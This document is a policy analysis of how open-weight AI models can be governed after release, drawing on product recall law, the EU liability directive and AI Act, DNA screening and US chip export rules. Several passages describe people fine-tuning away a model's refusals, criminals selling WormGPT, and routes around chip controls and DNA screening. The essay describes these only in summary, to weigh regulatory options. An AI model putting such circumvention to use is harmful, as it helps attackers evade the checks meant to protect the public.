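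Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restrictions can move risk instead of reducing it. Many countries lack the hardware to train advanced models, so open weights are one of their few ways to avoid depending on foreign companies. If Western governments cut off that supply without offering an alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to informal copies and to providers outside Western regulation, where there is less oversight.

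The evidence for this is indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using forbidden AI tools. These examples show that people get around restrictions on things they want, but not that total harm rose as a result. An office worker using a forbidden chatbot is also a much smaller problem than a criminal with a hacking model. The argument is strongest for ordinary users, who would mostly accept supervision if they could get a good model that way. Gomes suggests offering them subsidised access to monitored cloud services, but concedes that people trying to avoid oversight would still go elsewhere.

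## Recall, repair and warning after goods are sold

Sometimes a developer learns that a model is dangerous only after publishing it. Makers of heaters, cars and heart implants are often in the same position, and product safety law sets out what they must do about goods that customers already own. These rules work fairly well for stock still in shops and for products whose owners are on record, but badly for cheap products whose owners nobody can identify.

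### Withdrawal, recall, correction and warning

A recall concerns products already in people's homes, while taking a faulty heater off a shop's shelves is a withdrawal. The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), uses "recall" only for measures meant to get a product back. American regulators use the word more loosely. Staff at the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which covers most household goods, call all corrective actions recalls because the public and the media respond more readily to that word, according to the CPSC's *How to Conduct a Recall*.

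A correction fixes the product where it is. The US Food and Drug Administration's guide for medical devices, *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*, counts repair, relabelling, inspection and even patient monitoring as corrections.

A maker that issues a warning tells owners about the danger and leaves them to act on it. A maker that can neither get the product back nor fix it may only be able to warn owners.

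### A recall step by step

Suppose a company sells an electric heater and then finds evidence that it can catch fire. In the United States, section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act (15 U.S.C. § 2064) requires the company to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) immediately if the evidence reasonably suggests a defect that could create a substantial hazard, even if the heater hasn't hurt anyone. Distributors and shops have the same duty. The company may investigate first, but after 10 working days the CPSC presumes that the company knows whatever a diligent investigation would have found.

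In the EU, the manufacturer reports to national authorities through a website called the Safety Business Gateway. It must describe the risk and, if it knows, say how many heaters are still in circulation in each country. It must separately report any accident in which the product killed someone or seriously harmed their health.

The next job is to stop sales. For six years, European sellers must be able to name the businesses that supplied them and the businesses they supplied, so officials can trace the heaters from the factory to the shop, but not to the customer. The CPSC can order a company to stop distribution, normally after a hearing, but most companies cooperate. Cooperating benefits them, because a company that starts a recall within 20 working days under the CPSC's Fast Track programme usually avoids an official finding that its product is defective.

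The company then has to reach the owners. Under Article 35 of the EU regulation, it must directly notify every affected customer it can identify, using the customer data it already holds. If it can't reach everybody that way, it has to publicise the recall as widely as possible, for instance on its website, on social media and in shops. Under Article 36, the written notice must have the headline "Product safety recall", show the product, describe the hazard and tell people to stop using the product at once. The company may not call the recall "voluntary" or "precautionary", because such words make people take it less seriously. The CPSC can also order a company to write to every buyer it knows of and to make public announcements.

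Under Article 37, the company must normally let customers choose between at least two of repair, replacement and refund, and customers pay nothing, including for postage. If a repair or replacement takes unreasonably long, the customer can insist on a refund. Customers can do the repair themselves only if it is easy and safe, in which case the company must send them the parts, instructions or software update. American law has the same three remedies, but the CPSC decides which to order, and a refund can be smaller if the customer has had the product for a year or more.

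Officials then check the recall's progress. European authorities can demand regular reports and decide when the company has done enough. The CPSC's *Recall Checklist* calls for monthly reports, posters in shops for at least 120 days and a notice that stays on the company's website indefinitely. But the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that only 61% of companies with recalls closed between February 2016 and May 2020 had sent in more than three quarters of their monthly reports.

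Some companies refuse to recall a product, and the CPSC can then warn the public itself. The product safety consultant Don Mays counts 422 CPSC recalls in 2025 and calculates that there would have been 541 if every company named in the agency's warnings had agreed to a recall.

### How much a recall gets back

The CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Transcripts* (2018) includes figures that CPSC staff presented in July 2017 on 865 closed cases from the mid-2010s. The overall correction rate, meaning the share of distributed products that companies had corrected, was about 65%, but for products that had reached consumers it was about 6%.

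The two figures are compatible if most of the corrected products had never been sold. For example, if companies corrected 90% of the goods in warehouses and shops and 6% of those in homes, an overall rate of 65% would mean that about 70% of all the goods were still in warehouses and shops. The 65% figure therefore mostly measures the withdrawal of unsold goods, and it greatly overstates how well recall works once goods are sold.

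| Group of recalled products | Share corrected in consumers' hands |
|---|---|
| All products | About 6% |
| Price under $20 | 4% |
| Price $1,000 to $4,999 | 15%, or about 33% without one very large recall |
| Price $10,000 or more | About 32% |
| Personal care products | About 30% |
| Recalls announced by press release | 6% |
| Recalls where the company could contact nearly all buyers | About 50% |

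A low correction rate doesn't necessarily mean that people are still in danger. Someone who hears that a $10 lamp is faulty may throw it away without claiming a refund, and the company never finds out. At the workshop, Charles Samuels, a lawyer at Mintz Levin, told the CPSC that it was using the wrong measure and should count only products still in use. An earlier CPSC study of 32 recalls came closer to that measure. It found that about 25% of the consumers believed to be using a recalled product had contacted the company, according to the CPSC's *Report to Congress Pursuant Section 104(e) Recall Notification Effectiveness*.

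The rate can also overstate how many products are fixed, because the CPSC counts a product as corrected when a customer asks for a repair kit, without knowing whether they fitted it. In three of the 865 cases, people died after the company had announced the recall.

Figures for children's products are less complete. For its *Recall Reality Report* (2024), the advocacy group Kids In Danger requested records on 96 recalls from 2022 and got usable data for only 34. In those 34 recalls, companies had refunded, replaced or repaired 22% of the products, according to 6abc's *Nonprofit dedicated to protecting children releases report on recall effectiveness*. The rate may well be lower for companies that failed to file proper reports.

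### Why it helps to know the buyers

Companies that could contact nearly all their buyers corrected about half of the recalled products, while those that relied on a press release corrected 6%. Some of this difference probably comes from the products themselves, since companies are more likely to have the addresses of people who bought something expensive. But *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018), the CPSC's summary of the workshop, treats direct notice as the most effective method and makes improving it the first priority.

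Two of the best results in the CPSC data came from recalls of emergency transmitters, which people press to call for help. Each recall involved roughly 200,000 devices, all already with consumers. The companies had the users' contact details, and the users had an obvious reason to want a working transmitter.

The EU regulation is meant to create more such lists. A company that runs a loyalty scheme or a product register must let customers give contact details to be used only for safety messages. The European Commission can also require companies to offer registration for particular kinds of product.

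Cars are the best case for registration, because governments already keep records of who owns them and dealers do recall repairs for free, yet a large minority of faulty cars stay on the road. An older meeting summary by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission gives a completion rate of about 72% for American vehicle recalls. More recently, the trade publication Digital Dealer reported that owners had brought in about 50.3% of the vehicles recalled in 2025 by February 2026, though some had had only a few weeks to do so. The US road safety agency's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* allows more time, giving each recall's rate after eight quarterly reports.

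### The Sprint Fidelis heart lead

An implanted defibrillator, connected to the heart by a wire called a lead, gives the heart an electric shock when its rhythm becomes dangerous. In October 2007 the American company Medtronic recalled its Sprint Fidelis leads because their conductors fractured too often, as *Rationale and design of the Lead Evaluation for Defibrillation and Reliability study* explains. A broken lead could deliver painful, unnecessary shocks or fail to deliver one that the patient needed. Doctors had implanted about 268,000 of these leads worldwide.

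Medtronic stopped selling its Fidelis defibrillator leads and asked hospitals to return unused ones, but advised against routinely removing leads that still worked. Tissue grows around a lead over time, and pulling the lead out can tear a vein or the heart. In Medtronic's early data, about 2.3% of the leads had failed within 30 months, though later studies found a higher failure rate. By comparison, the review *Managing patients with advisory defibrillator leads* cites a study by Parkash and colleagues in which 8.1% of patients had major complications when surgeons removed a lead, and one died. Another centre had one fatal complication in 308 removals. The right choice therefore depended partly on the surgeon and on how long the lead had been in place.

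For most patients, the "recall" consisted of information and check-ups, and the faulty wire stayed in place. Clinics adjusted the defibrillator attached to the wire so that it would detect a fracture sooner, and they watched for early signs of fracture. In 2008 Medtronic released software that made the defibrillator sound an alarm when a fracture seemed likely. Clinics could load it into devices already in patients' chests, which gave those patients some protection.

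This depended on clinics knowing their patients and on patients turning up. Communication was still uneven. The study *Recalls of Cardiac Implants in the Last Decade* looked for safety information from regulators in 39 countries and found detailed recall notices from only eleven, although the search was only in English, German and Chinese.

A hospital that runs a faulty open-weight model is in some ways like one of these patients. It could keep using the model and add a filter or a human check around it.

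### WizardLM-2 and the copies that stayed online

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2, a family of open-weight language models, and deleted it within hours. They had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Microsoft required its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, according to a news report quoted on Slashdot.

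By the time Microsoft withdrew the models, people had downloaded them, and they soon posted copies elsewhere. Microsoft had used a permissive licence that it could not revoke, so those people had good reason to think they were allowed to share the models. At least one business was already selling access. The hosting company OctoAI says in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* that it launched the largest version almost as quickly as Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI then ran its own toxicity test.

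Microsoft had not found that WizardLM-2 was dangerous, so people had little reason to delete their copies. A clear warning of serious harm might have persuaded more of them, especially companies with reputations to protect, but probably no warning would have persuaded everyone.

A given correction rate prevents less harm when owners can copy the product. If 100,000 people have a faulty heater and the maker corrects 65% of them, 35,000 remain, and the number of fires should fall by roughly 65%. If 100,000 people hold a dangerous weights file and 65% delete it, any one of the remaining 35,000 can supply everyone else. Even if only one copy remained, there would be 131,072 copies (2^17) after 17 weeks if everyone who had the file gave it to one new person each week.

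Deleting every copy of even a slightly popular model is close to impossible. Suppose only 1,000 people have the file and each is independently 99% likely to delete it when asked. The chance that all of them do is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. The EU AI Act lets regulators order a model's recall, but such an order is also unlikely to get every copy deleted.

A partial recall can still prevent accidents. Suppose an open-weight model sometimes recommends the wrong dose of a medicine. If the hospitals responsible for 65% of its use replace it, the number of wrong doses should fall by about 65%, much as with the heaters. Forgotten copies on other people's hard drives don't harm those hospitals' patients.

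In November 2025, Google removed its open-weight model Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people could try it, after US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that the model had generated a false accusation of sexual misconduct against her. Google left the weights available to developers. The removal did not affect copies already downloaded, but it closed an easy route by which ordinary people might ask the model a factual question and believe the answer.

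### The duty to warn

Sellers can warn people without getting anything back, which makes warning the part of product safety law that is easiest to apply to open weights. In 1998 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that summarises US case law, set out when a seller should warn people about a danger it discovers after the sale. Not every state follows its version, but it gives four useful conditions:

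- the seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm
- the seller can identify the people to warn, and can reasonably assume they don't know about the risk
- the warning can reach them, and they can act on it
- the risk is great enough to justify the cost of warning

The institute was much more cautious about recalls. In its summary, a seller has to recall a product only if a statute or regulator requires it, but may be liable if it starts a recall voluntarily and carries it out carelessly.

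A developer of open weights can often meet these conditions for businesses that use its model openly. It can put a notice on the download page, write to the large companies that host the model, and email anyone who left an address. Hugging Face lets developers ask for contact details before a download. Meta has done this with its Llama models, so it has a list of people who downloaded them directly, but not of those who got a copy from somebody else. Registration for safety messages need not restrict what people do with the file, so it should not stop the model from counting as published under US export law.

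Compulsory registration has drawbacks, though. Some people want open weights because they don't want a company to know what they are working on, and a person with bad intentions can give a false name. A voluntary list would reach fewer people, but they would be the ones most likely to act on a message. The EU's rule that companies may collect only the minimum data and use it only for safety would be a sensible model.

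Unlike a warning about a heater that catches fire, a public warning about a model can also help criminals who may be looking for what it describes. If a developer announces that its model is good at breaking into banks, it tells criminals which file to download. The developer could follow the custom for software flaws and warn the banks and their software makers before the public. If a fault only endangers the user, such as wrong medical advice, the developer should publish the details at once.

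### Liability under the new EU directive

A developer may also have to pay for harm that it can no longer prevent. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date.

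Under these rules an injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

The European Union stated in the directive's preamble that software is a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and that the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. But information and "the mere source code of software" are not products. A developer might argue that a weights file by itself is only information. That argument seems weak, because people download the file to run it, but no court has ruled on the question under the new directive.

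Each heater reaches the market separately, so one sold in 2027 falls under the new rules even if its design is old. It is less clear whether the new rules apply to a weights file that a developer posted in November 2026 and someone downloads in January 2027.

#### The open-source exclusion

According to IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024), the directive excludes free and open-source software only when it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A student who posts a small model as a hobby should qualify. A company such as Moonshot AI probably can't rely on the exclusion just because its downloads are free, since it also sells access to its models and the free weights help attract customers.

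Many open-weight models may also not qualify as open-source software, because their licences restrict their use. If a business builds a non-commercial open-source model into a product it sells, the business can be liable for the model's defects, but the volunteers who made it are not.

#### Defects within the maker's control

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist when they put the product on the market. The new directive limits this defence when the defect comes from something still within the manufacturer's control, including software updates and the lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. A manufacturer that can supply updates counts as having control.

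The developer of a hosted model clearly has this control. If it learns about a dangerous fault and leaves the model running unchanged, it can't defend itself by saying that the model seemed fine at launch. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version, but a court might decide that this is enough control, in which case the developer could be liable for failing to publish a fix. According to the directive's preamble, it would not be liable merely because the owner of a copy failed to install it.

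A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it becomes a manufacturer itself. So a business that fine-tunes an open model to remove its refusals and sells the result should answer for the harm those changes cause. A victim could still sue the original developer, arguing that the safeguards were defective from the start because they were so easy to remove. The strength of that argument would depend on how much safety people are entitled to expect from a model that the developer openly invited them to modify.

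These rules give a developer of open weights a financial reason to test before release, since it can do little about faults it finds later. Awkwardly, they also leave a developer that keeps control of its model responsible for more of what happens after release than one that gives up control. The difference shouldn't be large for faults present at release, because both developers can be liable for those.

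Liability would be much less help to the victims of crime. Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, injury, property damage and the loss of personal data, but not for purely financial losses, so someone who sends money to a fraudster can't use it to recover the money from the developer. A company whose network is attacked can't claim at all. Victims would also have to find out which model the criminal used. If the developer is outside the EU, a victim can normally sue the importer or the developer's European representative instead, but a model downloaded for free from a Chinese website may have neither.

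## Control of the inputs and services that copies depend on

A government that can't reach the copies of a weights file can still regulate what people need to use them. A model needs a computer to run, and the largest models need computers that few people own. Most users also get the file from one of a few websites, and many rent the machine that runs it.

Once anyone can download a model's weights, requiring a licence to send them abroad achieves nothing, and US law exempts published files from licensing anyway. Requiring a licence to ship chips abroad can still matter, because nobody can copy a chip. Sherman (2026) points out in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls have historically worked far less well on digital goods, such as software and data, than on physical goods.

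Controlling an input achieves more when people badly need it, few companies supply it, and suppliers can recognise dangerous customers. Made-to-order DNA meets all three conditions fairly well.

### Screening DNA orders

Anyone can look up the genome of the smallpox virus in a public database, but building the virus requires physical DNA with that sequence. Most laboratories order their DNA from specialist companies, as the Canadian horsepox team did, so governments have asked those companies to check what they sell.

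A company that screens its DNA orders first checks the customer, for instance by confirming that the person works at a real laboratory. Software then compares the ordered sequence with those of dangerous microbes and toxins. If it finds a match, staff ask what the DNA is for before the company makes it. Under the US framework of April 2024, companies should also report suspicious orders to the FBI and keep records, according to *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*. Guidance from Rutgers University explains that a sequence doesn't count as a match if it also occurs in an unregulated organism. Without that exception, companies would stop many harmless orders, because dangerous microbes share many genes with harmless relatives.

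Tests of screening have found serious gaps. In 2023, researchers at MIT, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised pieces of the 1918 pandemic flu virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. A team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* in October 2025 that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. The team worked with the software's makers on an update that caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The MIT result is probably more worrying because it required no advanced technology.

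The American rules were unsettled in late 2026. The guidance was voluntary when it began in 2010. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the White House science office, made it a condition of federal research grants that scientists buy only from companies that screen. The Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* gives the starting date as 26 April 2025. Nine days later the president ordered a replacement within 90 days, but in September 2026 the official page, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, still described the new version as pending.

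People disagree about which rules apply in the meantime. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), interprets the president's order as already requiring screening for customers with federal research money. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) concludes that the order overrode the earlier funding requirement and left the next steps uncertain.

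Much commercial DNA synthesis falls outside rules based on federal funding, as ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) notes. An open letter of 3 June 2026, reported in HEAL Security's *Open Letter*, called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Its signatories included life scientists, technologists and former White House officials. Record-keeping matters because each company sees only its own orders, so investigators may need records from several companies to notice a pattern.

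Screening DNA orders puts little burden on honest customers. ARI cites a British analysis that put the security benefit at about £3.50 for every £1 spent, and some screening software is free. Screening costs little because the order shows what the customer is buying, and few scientists need DNA from a dangerous virus.

Screening will become less effective if laboratories make more of their own DNA. Benchtop synthesisers already let them do this for some work, so the 2024 framework also covered the makers of these machines.

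### The November 2026 chip rule

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after weights are public, but only at the right chokepoints. The US government's main chokepoint is advanced chips. For years it has required licences to send them to China, but a Chinese company could legally rent the same chips in another country, such as Malaysia. Advisory opinions from BIS, the US export-control agency, had long put rented computing power outside its rules, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

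BIS narrowed this gap on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre supplying a "significant volume" of computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centres that already supply such companies have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

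The same rule formally abolished BIS's only control on model weights, which covered closed models and which BIS had created in January 2025 but never enforced. At the same time, BIS was tightening its control on the chips used to train and run models.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million total processing performance (TPP), added up across any data centres that work as one. TPP is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790 million TPP with about 50,000 high-end chips, so 12 million TPP is about 760 of these chips.

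That is a serious limit on training. With 16-bit numbers, 12 million TPP allows 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second at most. If a training run achieves 40% of this, which is fairly typical, a model that needs 10^26 operations would take

10^26 / (0.4 × 7.5 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or more than ten years.

The threshold does much less to limit running a finished model. The chip maker AMD (2026) ran Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on eight of its MI355X processors, each rated at 10,100 trillion operations a second with 4-bit numbers. That is 40,400 TPP per processor and about 323,000 for all eight, so a Chinese company could run 37 copies this way without reaching the threshold.

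The rule therefore matters for open weights mainly because it could slow down Chinese developers, who publish most of the capable models. It does not affect models they have already published, or a fraudster in London who rents eight processors.

A Chinese developer has several ways round the rule. It can split its work between data centres that aren't linked, or hide behind a company registered elsewhere, although BIS expects data centres to investigate who owns their customers. It can also buy Chinese chips. Local Model Watch's *MiniMax-M4* (2026) links a new Chinese open-weight model with 2.74 trillion weights to Huawei's Ascend 950DT chip. Or it can buy American chips with a licence. In January 2026 BIS set conditions for selling Nvidia's H200 to China, including checks on customers and on remote use, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules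 to China*. IAPS, a think tank, estimates in *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* that those rules would allow sales of about 890,000 chips, and doubts that anybody could control who uses them or for what.

An essay in Lawfare argues that three years of chip controls have opened no lasting gap between American and Chinese AI. The gap might have been even smaller without the controls, so this doesn't show that they failed. But Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) is probably right that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, because better algorithms and a growing grey market weaken it. It recommends several layers of control instead.

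Chip controls also burden far more lawful users than DNA screening does. A DNA company can see the sequence it is selling, but a chip seller cannot tell from the chip whether the buyer wants to design medicines or attack a bank. BIS therefore relies on nationality and quantity. A Chinese carmaker that rents a thousand chips in Europe to test brakes could need a licence. Because of smuggling risks, BIS now also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Sales to companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the seller reports them, but a sale to a Brazilian hospital group needs a licence.

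### A server cluster and a laptop

The value of controlling chips depends on how large a computer the model needs. Two open-weight models from 2026 show the range. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Mini has 26 billion (Faisal, 2026, *Thinking Machines Ships Inkling 2 Mini*).

| | Kimi K3 | Inkling 2 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 2.8 trillion | 26 billion |
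| Size of the weights | 1,560 gigabytes | 13 to 26 gigabytes, at 4 to 8 bits per weight |
| Hardware for one copy | Eight data-centre processors with about 300 gigabytes of memory each | A Mac with 32 gigabytes of memory |
| Who supplies the hardware | A few chip makers and cloud companies | Any computer shop |

Moonshot advises using at least 64 processors to serve Kimi K3 to many customers at once, but vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a guide to running the model with a popular free program, gives eight as the minimum. Most people would still have to rent those eight, and the cloud company would have a record of who paid. Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop, so using it leaves no such record. *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* (Constantin, 2026) describes the model writing a flight simulator on a laptop during a flight.

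No government could realistically license laptops to control a model as small as Inkling 2 Mini. That model is also far weaker than Kimi K3, so for now the models that are easiest to run are generally the least dangerous, but this protection weakens over time.

Developers keep finding ways to fit more ability into less memory. Inkling 2 Mini reuses the same layers of weights repeatedly, so it can do more computation without more weights. Software can also reduce the memory a given model needs. Kimi K3 uses only about 4% of its weights for each token, so a computer can keep the rest in cheaper, slower memory. The post *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware* recommends doing this on second-hand servers instead of paying over $100,000 for a cluster. *Edge0-145B, el software que mueve 145.000 millones en un portátil* (Maldonado, 2026) reports on software meant to run a model with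 145 billion weights on a laptop using at most 29 gigabytes of memory, although the weights would take up about 73 gigabytes at four bits each.

To see how quickly this could matter, suppose that the memory needed for Kimi K3's level of skill halves at a steady rate. Getting from 1,560 gigabytes to 32 takes

log₂(1,560/32) ≈ 5.6 halvings.

That is just under three years if each halving takes six months, and between five and six years if each takes a year. Some laptops already have 128 gigabytes, so fitting the model on them would take only 3.6 halvings. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models able to run on a single gaming processor matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier. Small models often do better on benchmarks than in real work, so the true delay is probably longer, but it is still short compared with the time it takes to negotiate an international agreement on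 chips.

Even then, chip controls could limit how much someone does with a model. At the 80 tokens a second advertised for the Edge0 software, a laptop running nonstop produces about 7 million tokens a day. A hacking campaign that needs a billion tokens would take it almost five months, while a rented cluster could finish far sooner. Chip controls therefore help against crimes that require many attempts, such as searching thousands of companies for weaknesses. They help much less if a few good answers are enough, as they might be for someone trying to make a biological weapon.

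### Websites that host models

Most people look for models on Hugging Face and a few similar sites, so a rule for these sites would apply to only a handful of companies. American law is unclear about what the sites owe the public. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, points out that app stores and cloud companies already screen software to varying degrees, and finds it untenable that nobody is responsible for harm from hosting open models.

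Taking down a popular model requires finding its modified versions as well as the original. Alibaba's Qwen models have more than 200,000 derivatives, according to Just Security, and many of them keep most of the original's abilities. A site can block exact copies of a banned file by comparing digital fingerprints, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. So does converting a model into a smaller format for ordinary computers, which people do routinely. To catch these versions, the site would have to compare the weights themselves, which is possible but takes more work and can produce mistakes.

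Removals also move files to other sites. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for image-generating models, banned models that imitate real people after pressure from payment companies. In July, 404 Media reported that users had reposted more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. Users also reposted WizardLM-2 after Microsoft withdrew it. A ban that covered all the large sites would work better, but people could still share the files through torrents or a site in another country.

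Takedown therefore mostly deters casual users. It can also harm lawful users, because some companies' software downloads a model from Hugging Face each time it starts and would fail without warning if the model were removed. Researchers who want to study a dangerous model would also lose access, unless the site let them apply for it.

### Cloud companies and businesses that run models

A cloud company that runs an open-weight model itself and sells the answers has the same powers over customers as the developer of a hosted model. If it only rents out the machines, it has much less control. It usually knows who is paying and how many processors they use, but not which model they are running. To find out, it would have to inspect customers' private work, which a hospital or law firm would have good reason to refuse.

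Lawfare describes reports in 2026 that the Trump administration was considering an executive order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. The administration was also considering putting Moonshot on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign companies. A listing would make it harder for Moonshot to buy American technology, but wouldn't by itself stop an American from downloading its model Kimi K3. Liability for hosting would affect Americans directly. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models.

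Cloud companies would probably respond to such an order by dropping Chinese models, since checking each customer costs more than losing a few. Their customers could move to a foreign provider or buy their own hardware, which is easier for a large bank than for a start-up. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) lists authorised security testing and the analysis of sensitive data among the lawful uses that could be affected, and warns that restrictions could favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers. A narrower rule would require companies that sell a model's answers to filter requests and act on reports of abuse, and would leave most of these uses unaffected.

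Rules can also apply to businesses that use modified models. Drupal's founder argues on dri.es for regulating AI somewhat as states regulate driving, where carmakers, drivers and bars are each responsible for the part they control. A clinic that fine-tunes a model to advise patients chooses the training examples and decides whether a doctor checks the answers. Regulators can also find the clinic, and it has a reputation to protect, so it is likely to comply.

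Criminals won't follow the rules, but those who sell services to other criminals still have to advertise and collect payments. In 2023 someone sold subscriptions to WormGPT, a chatbot for writing fraudulent emails, reportedly built on the open-weight model GPT-J. The seller closed it that August, after the journalist Brian Krebs identified its creator in an article. Buyers who couldn't set up a model themselves lost their supplier, though GPT-J stayed online. By 2025 the security company Cato Networks had found new services under the same name, built on Grok and Mixtral.

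## EU duties for systemic-risk models whose weights are public

Unlike most of the rules described so far, the European Union's AI Act was written with AI models in mind. It puts duties on the developers of the most capable models, whether they host a model or publish its weights, and it lets the European Commission ask a developer to recall a model. The duties that apply before release suit public weights fairly well, but several of the later ones make sense only if the developer still controls the model.

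### Which models count

The Act covers "general-purpose" models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks. The company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is its provider, even if downloads are free. According to the European Commission, the rules also apply to providers based outside the EU, so they can apply to Moonshot AI.

Some of these models carry "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes specifically from abilities at the level of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the abandoned American rule on closed weights. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives

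6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 operations,

so an open-weight model from 2024 was already well above the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computation, based on its tested abilities, its number of users or the tools it can use. A provider above the threshold has to notify the Commission, but can argue that its model doesn't belong in the category.

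*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) criticises this as an all-or-nothing classification in a law that otherwise tries to match duties to the level of risk. The independent experts who drafted the EU's guidance for these models assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have the extra duties, but worried about estimates that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years.

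The Act exempts providers of open models from only some duties, though developers sometimes assume it exempts them entirely. Under Article 53(2), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 53*, they do not have to write technical documentation for the authorities or for businesses that build on the model. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

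The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. That is reasonable, because a hospital can learn very little from a file of weights about how the developer tested the model or where it tends to fail.

People who modify an open model usually do not have these duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that someone who fine-tunes a model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest testing whether the modification used more than one third of the computation used to train the original model. For Llama 3.1 405B, that threshold would be about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, and removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The original developer therefore has duties concerning a risk that someone else may have increased, even though that person usually has none under this part of the Act.

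### What providers must do before release

Article 55, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their infrastructure against cyberattack.

The details are in a Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow it has to show the Commission that it meets its duties in some other adequate way. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reprints the part for systemic-risk models.

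Providers can evaluate a model without controlling it after release. Under the Code, their testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the criminals in the scenario they are testing. They must also check whether safeguards survive attacks such as fine-tuning, and they should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. For an open model, this comes close to requiring worst-case testing. Outside evaluators normally have to test the model too, and the Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests.

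The provider must then decide whether the risks are acceptable. It sets measurable risk levels in advance and leaves a safety margin for test errors, later improvements in the model's abilities, and people getting around the safeguards. If the risks are too high, it must not proceed. Before launch, it writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In the report, the provider must justify its decision and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

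That last requirement is especially useful for open weights. A company that hosts a model can write "we will reconsider if people learn to bypass the refusals" and switch the model off if that happens. But if the company plans to publish the weights, it should treat that sentence as a reason not to publish, since people will probably remove the refusals within days.

The Code requires safeguards appropriate to how the provider releases the model, and gives examples. The value of these safeguards changes a lot once the weights are public.

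| Safeguard in the Code | After the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Works until someone trains the missing knowledge back in |
| Training the model to refuse | Anyone with a copy can remove it |
| Filtering requests and answers | Works only where the operator chooses to run the filter |
| Giving access in stages | Over once the weights are online |
| Giving others tools to reduce the risk | Works for people who want to use them |

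The Code mentions keeping the weights private at first as one form of staged access. It doesn't require this, but a provider that can't show that its other safeguards withstand fine-tuning may have no better option.

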